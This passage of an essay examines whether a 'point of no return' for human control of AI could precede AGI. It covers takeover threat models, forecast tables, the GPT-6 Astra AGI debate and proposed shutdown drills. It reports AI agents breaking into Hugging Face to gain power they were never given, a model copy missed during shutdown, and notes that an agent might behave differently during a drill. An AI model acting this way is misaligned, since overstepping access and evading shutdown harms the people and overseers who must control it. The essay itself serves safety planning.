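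The cases also suggest that how fast the systems act matters less than how soon a person or device reacts. The exchange's safeguard did not depend on anyone noticing the crash. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after the second message board appeared and six days after the attack ended. The delay did not make the agents prepotent, since OpenAI could have stopped them on any of those days. Agents that could do irreversible harm on a vast scale within 11 days would have become prepotent before anyone knew they needed to be stopped.

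## What this means for forecasts built on the arrival of AGI

People who work on AI safety often treat the expected arrival of AGI as their deadline. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 might decide in 2026 to spend four years on a doctorate, reckoning that this leaves two years for useful work. That plan fails if AI becomes impossible to stop in 2029, whether or not anybody has built AGI by then. The argument against using AGI as a deadline has two premises:

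1. People can reduce the risk from AI only before a point of no return, after which nothing they do makes much difference.
2. The point of no return can come before AGI.

If both are true, the expected date of AGI is not a safe estimate of how much time is left, even if it is the best single guess, because a safe estimate has to allow for things going wrong early.

The time to begin work comes earlier still. If a safeguard takes $L$ years to set up, and the point of no return is at $T_{\text{PONR}}$, people must start by

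$$T_{\text{PONR}} - L$$

Work on an inspection system that takes five years to build would have to begin in 2027 for the system to be ready in 2032. If the point of no return is in 2030, the work should have begun in 2025.

### The point of no return

The argument comes from a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. *The date of AI Takeover* defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo thought this might happen years before AI held any political power, and years before familiar milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of the world economy in four years. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says much the same about existential risks in general. Ord focuses on the time when people can still act, which may be long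 before the event itself.

In the first of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has built a superhuman agent but keeps it contained because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The AI they build might take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to prevent that.

The other two examples involve no AGI. In one, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than anyone's ability to make them safe. They are so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power. In the other, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. The community of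 people trying to reduce the risk might also have broken up, or become worse at finding the truth.

These are short sketches with no estimate of how likely they are. The persuasion example also requires an effect that lasts much longer than the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, which had mostly faded within months. But premise 2 is only that the point of no return *can* come before AGI, and a plausible story is enough to support that.

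A more serious criticism is that influence rarely disappears on a particular date. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose it over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If their influence halves every three years, it falls to a quarter of its original level after six years and to about a tenth after ten. The point of no return therefore comes four years later if it is set at a tenth rather than a quarter.

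The date of a point of no return also depends on what people are able to do. One critic compared it to the last moment to catch a falling ball. A net that can hold a ball moving at up to 10 metres per second has to reach it within about a second of its release, while a net that can hold one moving at 20 has about two seconds. A point of no return for a few researchers may not be one for a government with the power to close data centres. Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the influence of a particular group, relative to what that group has now.

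This criticism makes the point of no return hard to forecast, but it doesn't support using AGI as the deadline instead. If influence declines steadily, some of it is lost with each year of delay, so there is even less reason to wait for a milestone.

### Why Kokotajlo's test is weaker than prepotence

Kokotajlo asks whether a particular group can still reduce the risk, given how everyone else is likely to behave. Prepotence depends on what humanity could do if it acted together, and a small group can lose its influence long before humanity loses that ability.

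None of Kokotajlo's three examples describes a prepotent AI at the moment when he thinks it is too late. If everyone agreed, the rival developers in the first example would not build their agents, the owners in the second would withdraw their profitable AI systems, and the persuasion tools in the third would no longer divide people. His essay therefore supports premise 2 well as he means it, but it is not evidence that prepotent AI can precede AGI. That claim rests on cases such as Critch's automatic retaliation systems.

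The two tests can also come apart in the other direction. After AI becomes prepotent, people may still be able to steer it, and steering could reduce the risk of extinction a great deal. Only unsurvivable AI settles the order, because nobody can reduce the risk of extinction once it is in use:

$$T_{\text{PONR}} \le T_{\text{MPAI}}$$

Kokotajlo's weaker test is usually more useful to somebody planning a career, since political deadlock can end their influence as surely as unstoppable AI can. Prepotence is the better test for an international body deciding whether coordination could still work, because it shows what coordination could achieve.

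### What forecasters are asking

Nearly all AGI forecasts are about what an AI will be able to do. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, now refers to "weakly general" AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) summarises its criteria. An AI must pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, do well on a language comprehension test, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. One unified system must do all of this, so four separate programs joined together would not count. In February 2021 the forecast was 2036. By July 2026 it was August 2028.

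Anthony (2020) posed the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine through text, images and audio. In October 2025 the median forecast was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 gives September 2032, and Metaculus's list of questions gave October 2032 in July. The October 2025 forecast put a quarter of the probability before October 2028, so even someone who accepted AGI as the deadline would have been wrong to plan as if 2033 were guaranteed.

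*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a much more demanding definition of AGI and got much later dates. It surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. To count as AGI, an AI had to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives his forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and where its forecasters disagree, he prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also forecasts a point of no return, which he defines as when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

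| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Does it concern stoppability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One unified system passes four tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | August 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One unified system passes a long adversarial Turing test and other tests | October 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | No |
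| Astral Codex Ten, AGI | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | No |
| Astral Codex Ten, point of no return | People could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 10 years after AGI | Yes |

Only the last of these forecasts concerns whether people could stop AI, and its scope is limited. It assumes an AI with goals, so it may not cover an automated economy that has none. It also measures the point of no return as an interval after AGI, which largely excludes a narrow system that reaches that point before AGI arrives. And people might fail to stop AI only because they don't coordinate, so the forecast is again a weaker test than prepotence.

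The Metaculus definitions may also exclude distributed systems. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria, which specify "a single unified software system". A patchwork AGI made of thousands of specialised agents might not qualify, even if it ran most of the world's industry. The forecast could therefore be accurate about unified systems without indicating when a distributed one will arrive. This is a stronger reason for concern than the possibility of a truly narrow prepotent AI, because it doesn't require showing that a system without general intelligence could defeat humanity.

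Critch and Krueger themselves use an AGI-like forecast to explain why research on existential safety should start soon. They cite a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Their conclusion that the work is worth starting now is sensible whichever milestone one prefers, but their concept of prepotence implies that the survey measured the wrong event.

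### Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026 several prominent people said that AGI, which all these forecasts place in the future, had already arrived. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people would probably look back on this time, and perhaps on this model, as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Days later Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, it was his second such declaration that year.

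Huang has a commercial interest. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes that the same post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units used to train Astra. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that he offered no specific definition or further evidence.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI never formally claimed in its launch materials that Astra met this definition. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores are large advances in autonomy, but they do not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

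ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. With the second kind, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life.

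The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also impressed but unconvinced. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, and would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. On launch day, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Three days later, Diario TI reports, he thought Astra might manage one or two.

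AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It also raises the question of what counts as one system. OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society rightly says that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily Astra's. But what a company's AI can do to the world depends on the combined abilities of all its systems.

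People who examined Astra in the same month could place AGI in September 2026 or decades later. They disagree mostly about the definition of AGI, so more evidence about Astra would not necessarily settle the matter. Their disagreement also has little bearing on whether AI can be stopped. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. If Astra is AGI, then OpenAI could still withhold its next model after the supposed deadline, AGI's arrival, had passed.

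### How often prepotence might come first

A simple calculation shows how far an AGI date could mislead. Suppose that AI has a constant 1% chance each year of becoming prepotent without AGI, and that AGI has its own constant yearly chance of arriving. Suppose also that the two are independent. If the median wait for AGI is $m$ years, its rate of arrival is $(\ln 2)/m$, and the probability that prepotence comes first is approximately

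$$P = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + (\ln 2)/m}$$

Metaculus forecasts AGI in October 2032, six years away. With $m=6$, AGI's rate is about 0.116 a year, and the probability that prepotence comes first is about 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI in 2050, 24 years away. With $m=24$, the rate falls to about 0.029 a year, and the probability rises to 26%. People who expect AGI late therefore have more reason to worry about what might come before it, because there is more time for it to happen.

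On the same figures, the median wait for whichever event comes first is about five and a half years instead of six in the first case, and about 18 years instead of 24 in the second. Someone who used the experts' date as a deadline would overestimate the time available by about six years, even if that date were right for AGI.

Nobody has measured the 1% rate, and the probabilities depend heavily on it. At 0.1% a year, they are only about 1% and 3%. The obstacles that narrow systems face, including people's ability to change their defences, could easily justify a rate that low or lower.

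Independence is also doubtful, because both events depend on many of the same things. Faster chips and better training methods would probably bring both forward, while a shortage of computing power or an international pause would delay both. If whatever pushes AGI's median from six years to 24 also cuts the yearly chance of prepotence without AGI to a quarter, or 0.25%, the probability that prepotence comes first stays at 8%, because both rates fall by the same factor. It rises to 26% only if AGI slows down while the yearly chance of prepotence without AGI stays at 1%.

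If governments restricted general-purpose models but left specialised ones alone, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about a taboo on AGI, developers would have a reason to put more effort into narrow systems. AGI would then be delayed while the danger from prepotent AI without general intelligence grew.

The chance of prepotent AI arriving in a given year is probably not constant. The abilities that could make AI prepotent may mostly appear when AI is already close to general, so prepotent AI might arrive only a few months before AGI. For planning, the length of that gap matters more than which comes first. A research programme timed to an AGI forecast could be useless if prepotent AI arrives ten years before the forecast date, but a gap of two months would do little harm.

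### The case for forecasting AGI anyway

One good argument for AGI forecasts is that general progress drives most of the routes to prepotence. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, and both technological autonomy and the Production Web would probably require something close to general intelligence. If so, the forecast date for AGI roughly indicates how soon several dangers might arrive, even if AGI itself causes none of them.

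Defenders of these forecasts can add that the remaining routes look improbable. Of the narrow systems tested against the definition, only automatic retaliation met both criteria, and that was in a hypothetical scenario with weapons able to kill everyone. A planner who gave equal weight to every imaginable narrow catastrophe might neglect the more likely ones.

AGI questions are also easier to resolve. A judge can check whether a machine has passed a specified test, but nobody can observe what would have happened if all the people in the world had suddenly agreed to switch something off. Questions of the second kind are conditional, and often causal too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. AI forecasters from about a year earlier did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested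 them on conditional questions. Standard conditional forecasts may also measure what tends to accompany an event rather than what the event causes. For example, a forecast that stoppable AI is more common in countries with shutdown laws would not show that the laws made it stoppable.

This last defence is weaker than it was before September 2026. Metaculus can resolve its questions because it fixed the tests in advance, but more precise tests may have less to do with the outcome people fear. A broader definition, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, is closer to what matters but much harder to apply. Questions about particular abilities are worth asking because they are easier to resolve, but that does not justify treating the answers as the time left to act.

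The first two defences are stronger, and they justify continuing to use AGI forecasts as one input, but not ignoring the early part of a forecast's range or the chance of a prepotent distributed system that never meets the definition of AGI.

### AGI without loss of control

An AGI date can also set a deadline too early. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology after some commentators had called OpenAI's earlier model o3 a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which undoubtedly worked and quickly affected a war. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither as clear nor as quick to have effects, because no particular level of ability has special significance and a new model changes little until people use it.

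One critique divides definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a flaw in each. Definitions based on impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describe the state of the world and can't be tested in a laboratory. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society allows it to experiment on people. Definitions based on a system's internal workings are hard to apply, because researchers can't easily observe whether a machine understands anything. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that pass the benchmark without being useful.

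Their central distinction is between capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks, and power, the ability to change the environment. People decide how much power to give a system, so an extremely capable AI could remain a tool under human supervision. An AGI that only advised people, for example, might change very little.

One objection is that good advice can be a form of power. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI that company heads could consult on most or all of their big decisions. The essay argues that such a system would be AGI or nearly so, even if it only answered questions. It would not be prepotent as long as the executives could ignore it. But if every company that ignored it lost business, its advice would shape the economy much as the management assistants do in Critch's story.

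Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the idea of a critical point at which people can no longer remain in control. This conclusion is less secure because it relies on companies having strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and on regulation to reinforce those reasons. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not given its agents the power to attack another company, but they acquired it by breaking in. People may design the environment in which AI operates, but they do not always design it well. The distinction between capability and power is still sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people will prevent capable AI from gaining power.

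The argument about timing is more persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Alexander expects faster but not immediate adoption. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread comparably, but AI has so far spread faster and could do much of the work of its own deployment.

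He expects AI to surpass the best human experts before it has finished spreading. His median estimate is that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields four years after AGI. The separate point of no return might require both superhuman ability and wide adoption, so he puts its median at ten years after AGI, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 25% chance of more than fifty. He calls this estimate a "hand-wavey" combination of his others. He thinks superhuman persuasion could bring the point of no return forward by convincing people not to stop the AI.

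If he is right, people who treat AGI as the end of their influence will give up much too soon. After an announcement like Huang's, they might conclude that nothing more can be done, when they could have a decade left to write laws, maintain human skills and limit what AI controls. They might also rush out poor safeguards to meet a false deadline. An AGI date can therefore be too early or too late as an estimate of when people lose their influence, by an amount that depends on how they deploy AI as well as on how intelligent it becomes.

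### What else forecasters could watch

Developers already use some milestones narrower than AGI. OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks against well-defended systems largely by itself. Astra was the first model to cross this threshold. Business Standard reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. OpenAI responded by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

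The cyber classification determined who could use what, whereas Brockman's remarks about AGI only prompted an argument about definitions. The threshold doesn't require generality, so a specialised hacking system could cross it. It also bears on whether an AI can be stopped, since one that can break into well-protected computers could spread to places its owner can't reach.

But a capability threshold covers only one part of the problem. Neither skill at hacking nor the ability to copy itself makes a model prepotent, and thresholds for individual models miss groups whose members are each below the limit. The developer also usually sets the threshold and judges whether its own product has crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used that discretion to downgrade self-replication, so a forecaster who relied on their thresholds could find that the milestone had been removed.

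Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about AGI, but they want early-warning systems for another milestone, recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI with less and less human help. Either milestone could arrive without the other. Recursive self-improvement would be a useful warning because it would shorten most other time estimates, including those for narrow systems. However, faster research would not necessarily make AI harder to stop unless someone also deployed the results.

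Measures of dependence would come closer to what makes shutdown difficult. For each essential service $i$, let $S_i$ be how long people can manage without it, and let $R_i$ be how long they would need to restore it without AI. People can withdraw the AI without disaster if

$$R_i \le S_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Suppose a city can manage for three days without electronic payments, but its banks would need two weeks to bring back an older system. The city could close this 11-day gap by keeping the older system ready or storing cash. A government could publish the number of services with such a gap and track it from year to year.

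Dependence alone rarely makes a system prepotent, but it may be a better guide than prepotence to what governments would do. A growing list of gaps would be evidence that a shutdown would do more harm each year and that political support for one was likely to shrink.

The most direct approach is to test whether people can withdraw systems already in use. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model after the Hugging Face attack was an unplanned test of this kind. The company at first overlooked one version, even on computers it controlled. A planned drill could measure how long people take to find every copy, how many copies they miss, and which services fail. Regulators could begin with one company, then test an entire industry for a day.

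Drills would also give forecasters questions they could resolve, such as "Will any country run its electricity grid for a week without AI by 2030?" The broader question, "Will humanity be able to stop AI in 2032?", is nearly impossible to judge. A set of questions about drills would partly cover the unanimity clause, since the participants in a drill have already agreed to cooperate.

A successful drill would be limited evidence, because it would cover only that year's systems under conditions the organisers had chosen, and an agent that recognised the drill might behave differently in a real shutdown. No drill could safely test whether people could reverse a change to the atmosphere or recall an organism from the wild. A failed drill would be more informative. If people could not withdraw a system even when everyone involved was trying to, they would have found a serious problem while there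 might still be time to fix it, whatever they believed about when AGI would arrive.
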